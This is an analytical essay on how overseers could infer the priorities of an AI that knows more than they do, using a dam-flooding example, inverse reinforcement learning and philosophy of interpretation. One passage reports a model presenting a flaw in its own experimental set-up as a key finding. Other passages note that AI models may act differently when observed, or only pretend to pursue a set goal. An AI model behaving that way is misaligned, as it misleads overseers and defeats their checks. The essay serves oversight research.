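# Interpreting the priorities of an artificial mind that knows far more than we do

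## Three ways a machine can know more than the people judging it

Interpreting the priorities of an artificial agent means working out what it ultimately cares about, and how it ranks those things, from what it does, what it says when asked, and how its actions turn out. People do this with each other all the time, and it mostly works because both sides know roughly the same things. When a machine knows far more than its observers, a strange or harmful act may come from bad priorities, or from good priorities combined with a fact that only the machine knows.

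This situation is called epistemic asymmetry, a lasting difference in what two parties can observe, infer or conceive. A gap between colleagues that forwarding an email would close does not count. The gap between a patient and a surgeon does, though the patient can at least ask a second surgeon. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on authority over very capable AI, calls asymmetry "bounded" roughly as long as this kind of independent check is available. Under "radical" asymmetry, overseers can no longer evaluate the agent independently, or not well enough to keep their checks on it working. The paper treats the distinction as a matter of degree, with no sharp threshold.

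### The dam and the farm

Suppose a machine manages the dams on a river. It reads the gauges, sets the gates and answers to a river authority. On a dry day in August, with no rain in the forecast, it opens a spillway (the channel that carries surplus water past a dam) and floods a farm downstream. The farmer, who had no warning, loses the year's crop, and the dam looks the same afterwards.

Perhaps the machine foresaw a dam failure. Earth dams can fail in dry weather, when water seeping through the embankment carries soil away from the inside, and lowering the reservoir reduces the pressure on the embankment. Or perhaps the machine does not care about farms. It had to reach a certain water level by the end of the month, the spillway was the quickest way to do it, and the machine gave no weight to the crop. Or perhaps it made a mistake because a stuck gauge wrongly showed the reservoir about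 to overflow.

| Reading | What the machine believes | What it cares about | What would support the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The dam will soon fail (true) | The farm, and the town below the dam even more | Damage inside the embankment; a forecast of failure that predates the release |
| Indifference | The dam is sound (true) | A target water level | A sound dam; a target that the release helped to meet; gentler options that the machine passed over |
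| Mistake | The reservoir will overflow (false) | The farm and the town | A faulty gauge; a different choice once somebody repairs it |

More than one of these readings can be true at once. A machine might correctly foresee the failure and still care nothing for the farms or the town, protecting the dam only because it cannot meet its targets without one. So if engineers dug into the embankment and found a cavity, they would learn that the machine had probably known something, but not what its priorities were. They would also want to know whether it could have released the water over a week, used another gate, or had somebody telephone the farm. If the machine knew about a harmless option and ignored it, that would count against the kind reading. But judging whether a slower release would have worked in time takes the same knowledge of the dam that the onlookers lack.

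They would also need to know what would have happened if the gate had stayed shut. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) starts from the problem that anyone can defend a decision that turned out badly by claiming that the alternative would have been worse, and no observation can confirm or refute the claim. The dam is an especially awkward case because, if the machine was right, opening the spillway prevented the collapse that would have proved it right.

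### Priorities, beliefs, plans and instrumental goals

The table separates beliefs from priorities. Priorities are what an agent ultimately cares about and how it ranks those things. Beliefs are what it takes to be true, including what it expects each available action to bring about. A plan is a course of action the agent chooses because it believes the course will serve its priorities. An instrumental goal is something the agent seeks as a means to a further end. For example, a machine that wants to protect a town may aim for a low reservoir, but it would drop that aim if a low reservoir stopped helping the town.

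*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model, a map of which facts influence which others and how strongly. It represents the agent's goal separately, as a quantity that the agent acts to maximise. This is enough here, and it doesn't require settling the separate dispute over whether a machine has beliefs in the full human sense.

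The machine's actions depend on both its beliefs and its priorities. If it had the same priorities but believed the dam was sound, it would keep the gate shut. If it still expected the dam to fail but ranked the farm above the town, it might also keep the gate shut. Quite different pairs of beliefs and priorities can lead it to open the gate. Instrumental goals make its priorities still harder to infer. An observer who watches the machine lower one reservoir after another could easily conclude that it likes low reservoirs, when lowering them is only a means to something else.

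The thesis *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026) describes a real flood-control design in which these parts are separate. It uses two neural networks, which are programs that learn from data. A "Flood Evaluator" learns from historical records to predict the water levels that a given schedule of gate and pump movements would produce. A "Flood Manager" learns to produce schedules that minimise floods and wasted water, which can mean releasing water in advance to make room in the reservoir. It could not learn by copying past operators, because their schedules had often ended in floods. The Evaluator serves as the system's beliefs, and the quantity that the Manager minimises stands in for its priorities. The schedule is the plan, and spare room in the reservoir is an instrumental goal.

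If this system flooded a field, an engineer could compare the Evaluator's predictions with measured water levels, then separately look up what the Manager counts as a loss. Most large general-purpose models can't be divided so neatly into a part that predicts outcomes and a part that values them. Friedl and colleagues note that even the beliefs of such a system may be hidden from its developers.

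### The observation, inference and concept gaps

Friedl and colleagues also distinguish observable facts, which an agent has immediate access to when making a given decision, from latent facts, which it does not. The same fact can be observable for one party and latent for another. When people question a machine, the latent facts that matter are the ones the questioners cannot directly observe, whether or not the machine can.

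In an observation gap, the machine has data that people lack. The paper's example is Neptune. Astronomers had worked out that it existed, and roughly where, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but none of them had found it in the sky until September 1846, when Johann Galle turned a Fraunhofer telescope on it. The telescope gave Galle data his colleagues lacked, which he used to correct the calculated position by one degree. At the dam, the machine alone might receive readings from pressure sensors inside the embankment. Publishing the readings would close this gap, at least for people able to interpret them.

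In an inference gap, both sides have the same data, but the machine can draw conclusions from it that people cannot. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams everything to its human owner from its camera and its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The owner can't interpret the LiDAR points. Neither the owner nor the drone can observe the true shapes of the surrounding objects directly, but the drone has a better model of how shapes produce points, so it guesses the shapes much more accurately. In the dam example, an inference gap would arise if the pressure readings were all on a public website, and the machine detected a cavity where the authority's engineers saw ordinary noise.

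A very large inference gap appeared in mathematics in November 2026. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI system Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Anyone can download the proof, but McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that no human has read the code through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

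People have begun to catch up. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide in the style of ordinary number theory, but it still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation, but it also does not derive a bound it needs. In the meantime, mathematicians can trust the theorem because proof checkers exist. A river authority has no such checker for the decision to flood a farm, and even from a certified forecast of dam failure it would learn little about what the machine cares about.

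In a concept gap, the machine uses concepts that people don't have. Friedl and colleagues call this "ontology mismatch" and exclude it, because their proofs assume that human and machine divide the world into the same variables. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that humans and machines form different concepts and that people will need new words for the machines' concepts. Its evidence includes AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human. Researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from it and taught them to four top grandmasters. It is encouraging that people could learn these concepts, although grandmasters are not typical students. At the dam, the machine's decision might rest on some property of the whole river that hydrologists have never named. Giving people the sensor data would not help much, because they would not know what to look for.

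The line between the inference gap and the concept gap is blurry. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. A single result can draw on all three. Mathematicians had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need a new kind of mathematics. According to Williams, the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains ideas they can use elsewhere.

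Friedl and colleagues prove that training on feedback about an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee honest answers, so asking the machine to explain itself may not solve these problems.

### What "better informed" means

The mathematician David Blackwell precisely defined "better informed" in the early 1950s. In Babichenko's plain wording, one party is better informed than another if it has all of the other's information and some private information as well. For example, a machine that sees both the public river gauges and the sensors inside the dam is better informed than an engineer who sees only the gauges.

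This is a good definition because it is tied to decisions. According to the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), Blackwell's order ranks one source of information above another only if it is at least as useful for every decision problem, whatever the decision-maker wants. The better-informed party can always do at least as well by its own standards, because it can ignore the extra information, but it may do no better. Babichenko therefore calls a party strictly better informed only when the extra information improves the result it can expect, so a sensor that never changes the best choice of gate adds nothing in that sense.

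The order is also partial, so it leaves many pairs unranked. If the machine knows about the embankment and the farmer knows that a family is camping in the lower field, neither is better informed, however many more facts the machine has. Blackwell's sense fits the observation gap best. If we count only the live feeds, the drone and its owner are equally informed, because the definition compares what each receives, on the assumption that each makes full use of it. Calling a machine "better informed" across an inference or concept gap uses the term more loosely.

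An outsider who sees only how the chosen options turn out can sometimes tell which of two parties is better informed. Babichenko studies this problem for a decision-maker and a rival adviser who face a long series of choices. If both want above all to win the comparison, and they commit to their choices simultaneously, a suitable scoring rule identifies the better-informed one. When one reacts to the other, no such rule works in general. In the special case of a safe option against a risky one, scoring works if the adviser speaks first but fails if the decision-maker moves first, as when a farmer objects after the flood. With two options, no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the welfare that the best decisions would bring. The model also measures everyone's results on a single shared scale of welfare. Scoring compares only what the parties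 know, so it would not expose a very well-informed machine that cared about the wrong things.

### Where current systems know more, and where they know less

No current system is better than its users at everything. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get four related questions right four times each. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The exam's designers targeted weak spots by keeping only questions that some model had already failed. Individual human raters got only 90.8% right on the questions they tried. The results are better evidence that the models are inconsistent than that they lack knowledge.

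Nor do people win at everything visual. On *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, people correctly answered 71.3% of the questions about whether things lay within a given distance, against 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. (They answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.)

The models fall behind most clearly on open-ended work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models real tasks from their own research group, Epoch AI, and the best two met 65% of the standard for human staff. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at anything that needed judgment. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models reached the employee standard. In the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit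 so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had mistaken a flaw in its own set-up for a fact about the world, much as the dam machine does with a stuck gauge. On this evidence, a river authority should keep the "mistake" reading on the list even if its machine forecasts floods better than any hydrologist.

Mollick (2026) describes a harmless version of the same puzzle in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Asked to recreate a famously hard literature course in an engaging way, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 built a website that was accurate but joyless, and then, after a complaint, a children's game. It fixed each problem in minutes but noticed none of them unprompted. Mollick wondered whether the cause was a difference in taste, a badly specified request or a weakness in the AI, and said it was sometimes hard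 to tell.

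## Why choices do not separate what a machine wants from what it believes

One flooded farm fits at least three interpretations. Watching the machine for longer helps, but only to a degree, because other combinations of beliefs and priorities would have produced the same record, and some of them are very different from the machine's actual ones.

The usual model of such an agent is expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value (the "utility") of the result in each possible state of the world by the probability it gives that state, then adds up the products. It chooses the option with the highest total. The probabilities are its beliefs, and the utilities express its priorities.

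### The dam in numbers

Suppose flooding the farm causes a loss of 2 and a dam failure causes the town a loss of 100. The machine believes the dam will fail with probability p if the spillway stays shut and will certainly hold if the spillway is opened. It gives the town's loss a weight w relative to the farm's, where w = 1 means it takes both losses at face value. Opening the spillway then causes a loss of 2, and keeping it shut causes an expected weighted loss of 100 × w × p. The machine opens the spillway when w × p exceeds 0.02.

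The machine's choice depends only on the product of w and p. That product is 0.05 for both a "face-value" machine with w = 1 and p = 0.05 and a "town-first" machine with w = 10 and p = 0.005, so both open the spillway. Varying the size of the farm doesn't distinguish them, because both machines will flood any farm worth less than 5 and spare any farm worth more.

An onlooker who sees a dry August and a sound-looking dam might put the chance of failure at 0.001. If she assumes the machine agrees with her, she has to conclude that w exceeds 20, meaning the machine gives the farmer less than a twentieth of the weight it gives the town. But if the machine takes losses at face value and has better sensors, she has mistaken a difference in information for a moral fault. The opposite mistake is just as easy. A machine with w = 30 and p = 0.001 also floods the farm, and an onlooker who assumes it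 takes losses at face value will credit it with foresight it doesn't have.

### The rescaling result

The dam is a simple case of a general result, which Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, sets out. Take any state of the world, multiply the utility of everything that could happen in it by a constant, and divide the state's probability by the same constant. If the probabilities no longer add up to one, divide them all by their sum. Every choice stays the same. Each term in the agent's calculation is a probability times a utility, so the constant cancels, and the final division shrinks or stretches every option's total equally. Any belief that gives every state some probability can therefore replace any other, as long as the utilities change to match. (The dam calculation reweights only the town's loss, which is enough because the farm loses 2 in either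 state.)

Economists call utility "state-dependent" when the value of a result depends on which state the agent is in. Tsakas's example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers to pay $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for the policy. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers will calculate that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. She actually values money 81 times as much if he recovers and they can spend it together.

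The example comes from letters between the economist Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory. Savage admitted the problem was serious and added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Some theorists have replied that there is no problem, since all the rescaled accounts predict the same choices between bets. Tsakas answers that people often want to know the belief for other purposes. The husband's employer might renew his contract only if the chance of recovery is above 80%, and would decide wrongly if it trusted the 90% figure. A river authority would also want to know in advance which dam machine it has, because the accounts predict different choices once the beliefs change. Suppose engineers survey the embankment and convince both machines that the chance of failure is 0.003. The face-value machine now keeps the gate shut, since its product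 is 0.003, but the town-first machine still opens it, since its product is 0.03.

### What a longer record adds

Computer scientists call this kind of problem inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the agent's behaviour.

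Rawat and Rust (2026) survey inverse reinforcement learning and the corresponding work in economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. By their formula, in a problem with two states and two actions, a full account of an agent's rewards, beliefs and patience has eleven unknowns, but its behaviour supplies only two numbers (how often it takes a given action in each state). An observer therefore needs other information or assumptions to determine the rest. The largest published application they know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. This presumably worked because travellers' beliefs about the roads are close to what the map shows. Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards up to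 a constant, if the observer knows how each environment works.

Often the observer sees only part of the behaviour. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) study an analyst who knows how often somebody takes each action, but not what the facts were each time. In their example, the analyst knows how often a judge grants bail, but not how often the judge grants it to defendants who would reoffend. The judge may have had private information about each defendant before deciding.

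Such a record is consistent with a given utility function and a given prior (the judge's belief before any private information) if the analyst can fill in a certain table. It has a row for each action and a column for each state, and each cell holds the probability of that combination. The cells have to satisfy these conditions:

- Obedience: given how a row's probability is spread over the states, the action in that row is at least as good as any other action.
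- The state marginal: each column adds up to the prior probability of its state.
- The action marginal: each row adds up to the observed frequency of its action.

Suppose the dam machine has opened the spillway on one dry day in ten, and that before reading its sensors it gives failure a probability of 0.001. On the days it opens the spillway, obedience requires the probability of failure to be at least 0.02 / w. Those days are a tenth of the total, so they contribute at least 0.002 / w to the overall probability of 0.001, which means w is at least 2. The earlier onlooker assumed the machine had no private information and concluded that w was above 20, so allowing for hidden knowledge lowers the bound by a factor of ten. The record still rules out w = 1, but it puts no upper limit on w. If the machine instead started from a probability of 0.01, w = 1 would be consistent with the record.

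Doval and colleagues remark that the question becomes trivial if the prior and the utility function are both free. The analyst can always choose them to make the agent indifferent between all the actions it takes. At the dam, a machine with w = 1 that always puts the chance of failure at exactly 0.02 is indifferent between the two gate settings, so any pattern of openings would fit.

For a fixed utility function, the conditions rule out actions that no belief would make best, such as flooding the farm when a second gate would have worked just as well and harmed nobody. But the analyst drew up the list of states, and the machine might know about something that isn't on it, such as a crack beside the second gate.

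### Ways to pin down the beliefs

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) relates how the environment works, what the agent's goal is, and how the agent behaves. Planning works out the behaviour from the environment and the goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from the environment and the behaviour, and the paper adds a way to work out the environment from the goal and the behaviour. Someone who sees only the behaviour therefore needs to learn either the goal or the environment from another source before they can work out the other.

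Sometimes the goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, and so could infer what they believed about the effect of each direction of serve. In other cases, economists assume "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's beliefs match the real odds, which they then estimate from data. This might well be true of a very well-informed machine, but the people at the dam don't know the real odds, so they couldn't use them in place of the machine's beliefs.

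When the agent cares about the state itself, the remaining methods all need more than ordinary choices. Tsakas reviews most of them and adds the last one in this table.

| Method | What it requires | The difficulty at the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no stakes | The agent doesn't care which state is true, apart from what it wins or loses on the bet | The machine's job is to care whether the dam fails |
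| Pose hypothetical cases | The agent's choices if a given event had happened, or if the states had given probabilities | The machine has to choose as it would in the real case |
| Offer enormous payments | A limit on how much the state itself matters to the agent, so that payments can swamp it | It is unclear what to pay a machine |
| Let the agent influence the state | A state that is still open, and an agent able to change its odds | A cavity is already there or it isn't |
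| Supply information | An agent that updates on the evidence, and many repeated choices | The machine may already have the evidence, or know that it is wrong |
| Use a proxy | A second uncertain matter, with agreed odds, that is linked to the state but doesn't matter to the agent once the state is settled | The machine may know more about the proxy than the questioner does |

The proxy method would separate the two dam machines by offering them bets on a report. The questioner gives each machine a report predicting that the dam will fail, and tells it that there is an even chance that the report is worthless. The questioner then offers it two bets on whether the report is worthless, one that counts only if the dam fails and one that counts only if it holds. Once the dam's fate is settled, the machine has no reason to care about the report, so the odds it accepts depend on its beliefs and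 not on w. If a genuine report would raise each machine's probability that the dam will fail to 0.5, then in the bet that counts if the dam fails, the face-value machine puts the chance of a worthless report at 1 in 11, and the town-first machine puts it at 1 in 101. The questioner can work out p from the odds in both bets and the agreed even chance.

This method only works if the machine wants to win the bets and accepts that the chance is even. A machine that compares the report with its own sensors may see at once that the report is worthless. It will then bet at different odds, and the calculation will give the wrong p. The method is more likely to fail in this way when the machine is better informed.

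The method of Richens and colleagues suits AI agents that accept instructions. It gives an agent a series of either-or tasks and records which alternative it pursues. A competent agent tends to pursue the one more likely to succeed, so its choices reveal the probabilities it acts on. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered how the world worked with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. A variant recovers the agent's own picture of the world, even if that picture is wrong, provided the agent plans nearly optimally according to it. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part, such as a dam machine.

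However, this method requires the questioner to set the machine's goal. If the machine only pretends to pursue that goal, the method will mistake the effects of its real priorities for beliefs. The method is therefore a poor way to test whether a machine is obedient, though it works well for finding out what an obedient machine believes.

### When the agent may also plan badly

So far the agent has always chosen the option it considers best, but real agents often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow for this by splitting behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given that reward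 function.

They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every state and exactly how the environment works. Even so, every possible reward function is compatible with the behaviour, since some planner always makes up the difference. Three of the compatible pairs are absurd, or "degenerate":

- An indifferent planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. It fits with a reward of zero for everything. The dam machine wants nothing and opens spillways by reflex.
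- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It fits if the agent gets 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else. The machine wants to open the spillway on exactly the days when it opens it.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. It fits if the agent gets −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. The machine dislikes everything it does and does it anyway.

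Any sensible account of a machine's choices also has an opposite that fits them equally well. A machine that wants to protect the town and plans well would behave the same way as one that wants to destroy the town and gets every decision exactly backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) doesn't rule out these degenerate accounts. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any compatible account contains enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each degenerate account is just the behaviour plus a little extra code, so all three are close to this minimum. The reversed twin is only a couple of minus signs longer than the original. They argue that a sensible account of a human being is longer, because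 it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of choice. They support this last step with evidence from psychology but don't prove it. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

The result matters most to an observer who plans to act on the inferred reward. "Regret" is how much value a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the observer adopts, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible for any policy and any reward. Every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, so the observer can't rule that one out. Only what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions can help. These concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly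 rational, and nobody can learn them from the behaviour alone.

### Turning the result round

Armstrong and Mindermann proved this about machines reading humans. People reading a machine are in the opposite position, and not everything transfers.

The same decompositions exist for a machine's behaviour, including the degenerate accounts and the reversed twin, because the algebra doesn't depend on who is observing whom. Preferring the simplest account helps no more than it did with people. The true account of a machine might be much shorter than the true account of a person, especially if engineers built the machine from separate parts for predicting and valuing. But the degenerate accounts are still close to the minimum length, so the true account is at best about as short as they are.

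The regret bound doesn't apply directly, because the river authority is trying to decide whether to leave the machine in charge of the gates, not to satisfy the machine's preferences. A wrong decision could be disastrous, but the theorem doesn't quantify the harm.

The assumption that the observer knows the agent's full behaviour is in one way easier to meet with machines, because we can run a machine through ten thousand simulated situations and can't do that with a person. But Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that most results of this kind also assume that behaviour doesn't depend on being observed, and AI models can violate that assumption.

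The assumption that the observer knows how the environment works fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the agent's limitations, along with forgetfulness and poor planning. When the machine is better informed, the observer has the false beliefs, and the machine's actions based on its true beliefs look like bad planning or strange tastes. In this respect, the reversed problem is harder than the one they studied.

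People can get evidence about how the machine plans by watching it on tasks where they know the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between rewards and behaviour from such tasks. A machine that reliably wins at chess is not an anti-greedy planner, at least at chess. If the machine uses the same planner on the river, such evidence removes much of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. It does not affect the rescaling result, because the face-value machine and the town-first machine both plan perfectly.

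Researchers already apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function by comparing a model's answers with those of a baseline version, but notes that several reward functions can produce the same behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025) gives extra weight to comparisons that are ambiguous or that the reconstruction gets wrong, which narrows the candidate reward functions but doesn't reduce them to one. The human feedback itself can also leave the intended reward ambiguous.

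*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how its treatments work on the patients it has seen. The paper constructs two internal models that predict identical results for those patients but favour opposite treatments for new patients whose blood pressure is fixed by a second drug. Watching the AI treat the original patients could never reveal which model it has. The paper also proves that behaviour can't show whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Behaviour does put some limits on how much harm the AI expects to cause. These results assume that observers can measure what the AI is trying to achieve, or something closely related to it. If its real aim might be unrelated to what they measure, they can infer nothing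 about what it will choose in a new setting.

### How people explain an agent that may be ignorant

People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree about them, which seems to conflict with these results. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared normative assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) reports experiments that show people making some of these assumptions.

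The subjects saw maps of a small neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops, and the path that somebody took to lunch. In one episode, the person heads towards the café but ignores the closer doughnut shop and turns off into the other. In the second episode, the person takes a long way round to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. The subjects didn't know what the person liked, or whether the person knew which places were open. Thirty-one people wrote their own explanations of the doughnut episode, and 40 wrote explanations of the café episode.

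Subjects favored both false beliefs and plain preferences over weakness of will as explanations for the doughnut eater's choice. One wrote, "He did not know there was a closer location". Others thought he might just like the second doughnut shop better. A computer model that inferred beliefs, preferences and biases together gave the same top three explanations as the subjects.

In another experiment, 120 subjects knew that the person had accurate information and had seen earlier trips suggesting that the person liked the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The two experiments differed in several ways, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that people's assumptions about an agent's knowledge affect their conclusions about its wants. When 50 subjects saw somebody choose doughnuts twice and the café once, 54% inferred that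 the person preferred the café, so most were not simply counting choices.

This is encouraging evidence that people are willing to consider ignorance as an explanation. But the subjects never knew less about the neighbourhood than the person they were judging. The map showed them the closed noodle shop and the nearer doughnut shop, so at most they had to imagine somebody who didn't know what they knew. The onlookers judging the dam machine don't have the fact that would explain its behaviour. They could say at most that it may have known something they didn't, and that explanation would fit a callous machine just as well. Assuming that the machine is mostly right and mostly reasonable would narrow the possible accounts considerably, but the onlookers would have to base that assumption on something other than the machine's choices.

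## Interpreting a mind that is right where its interpreter is wrong

In philosophy, the principle of charity is the assumption that somebody is mostly right and reasonable. It is central to a theory that began with a thought experiment. A linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out what the speaker means and believes, without a dictionary or a translator. The American philosopher Donald Davidson called this task "radical interpretation" in 1973.

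According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, an interpreter can't tell what a speaker's sentences mean without knowing what he believes, and can't identify his beliefs without knowing what his sentences mean. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, but she can often tell that the speaker holds a sentence true before she understands it. If she assumes that most of his beliefs are true, she can use her own beliefs as a guide to his. If he makes the same sounds whenever a rabbit runs past, he is probably talking about rabbits. She checks this guess against what he says next, and adjusts the meanings and beliefs until they fit together. The dam machine poses a similar problem, with priorities in place of meanings.

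David Lewis gave his interpreter much more to work with. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and his whole history, down to the particles, and want to work out from them what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts settle the mental ones, not to offer a practical method, and he proposed six principles that link them. Two matter most at the dam. The rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, which Lewis spells out as maximising expected utility. The principle of charity requires Karl to believe and want what we think he ought to.

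### How charity misfires at the dam

Suppose the dam is about to fail and the machine knows it, but an onlooker is sure the dam is sound. She sees the spillway open and tries to interpret the machine charitably.

1. She assumes that the machine's beliefs are true. She thinks it is true that the dam is sound, so she credits the machine with believing that.
2. She assumes that the machine acts for good reasons, so opening the spillway must have been its best option given that belief.
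3. If the dam is sound, the release protects nobody and ruins a farmer's crop. The machine must therefore want something else that the release provides, such as a low reservoir.
4. She concludes that the machine doesn't care about farmers, and interprets its next action accordingly.

Each step of the interpreter's inference looks reasonable, but the conclusion is false. The more the machine knows that she doesn't, the more often she will have to invent a strange desire to explain what it does.

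She could apply charity to the machine's desires instead. If it wants what she wants, it must have opened the spillway because it believed the dam would fail. But she is sure the dam is sound, so she has to call that belief a mistake. Charity about its beliefs would lead her to call it callous instead. Neither kind of charity can lead her to the true explanation until she doubts her own opinion of the dam, because nobody can consistently think both that the dam is sound and that the machine correctly expects it to fail.

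Davidson could fairly reply that charity applies to the whole pattern of a subject's behaviour, and that an interpreter can revise any one belief she has ascribed. The onlooker and the machine agree about many things, such as where the farm is and which way the river flows. If the machine had also made a hundred flood forecasts that she doubted but that came true, she would have good reason to reconsider. This reply helps as long as she can check some of the machine's disputed beliefs.

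Davidson also accepted that several interpretations can fit all the evidence equally well. He compared them to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. The comparison is less reassuring at the dam, because the face-value machine and the town-first machine differ in more than the scale used to describe them. They have the same record so far, but they would act differently after a survey of the embankment.

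### Putting oneself in the machine's position

Lewis noticed that the simple version of charity is unfair to people with different evidence. In his improved version, the same method of reasoning should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. Likewise, the same basic values should produce our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's desires given his. Richard Grandy had published a similar idea, the "principle of humanity", in 1973. On his view, we should attribute to people the beliefs we would have in their position, including the mistaken ones. Philosophers disagree about whether Davidson's later version of charity needed this correction.

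These principles explain how a reasonable person can be wrong, but they also apply to a machine that is right. In an observation gap, the onlooker can ask what she would believe if she had read the pressure sensors inside the embankment. The answer depends on what the sensors showed, so she no longer has to assume that the machine shares her belief, and she knows which records to ask for.

The principle of humanity fails in an inference gap. Engineers who see only noise in the readings would still believe the dam was sound if they were in the machine's position, so they would attribute that false belief to the machine, and the strange desire along with it. Lewis's version requires a shared method of reasoning, which the engineers and the machine don't have. The engineers could instead ask what they would conclude with unlimited time and skill, but if they could answer that, there would be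 no gap.

The assumption of shared values is a bigger problem. Lewis's principle would favour the face-value machine over the town-first machine if the face-value machine's values were closer to ours. Assuming similar values is a sensible starting point with people, and Lewis regarded his general theory of persons as very well confirmed for human beings. But he allowed that training can change somebody's basic values (his example is learning to like raw eel), and a river authority is worried about what training has done to its machine. If it assumes shared values to interpret the machine, it can't then cite the interpretation as evidence that the machine shares them.

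Lewis ended his paper by declaring that a proof that two different solutions could fit all the constraints perfectly would only show that some constraints were still missing. The rescaling result comes close to such a proof if rationalization is the only constraint. Adding charity about values would rule out many of the alternatives, but someone would have to explain why that charity is justified for a machine.

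### The omniscient interpreter

Davidson once used an interpreter who knows everything to argue that nobody can be wrong about most things. In the passage quoted in *Skeptical Hypotheses and 'Omniscient' Interpreters* (Reynolds, 1993), this interpreter relies on her own beliefs, as everyone else does. To make sense of a speaker at all, she has to find that the speaker shares many of her beliefs. All her beliefs are true, so the speaker must be right about a great deal.

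In the dam example, the machine knows more than the onlooker interpreting it, and she is the one who is mistaken. Agreement with an omniscient interpreter would be evidence that the machine is right, but agreement with the onlooker is evidence only that it thinks as she does. If she insists on interpreting the machine as agreeing with her about the dam, she attributes her own mistake to it. An omniscient interpreter would see at once that the machine was right about the embankment, but would still have to work out how much it cared about the farm.

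Critics of the argument have objected that an ordinary interpreter and speaker might make the same errors. Davidson came to regret using the example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and it disappeared from his later work.

### Reading attitudes from the computation

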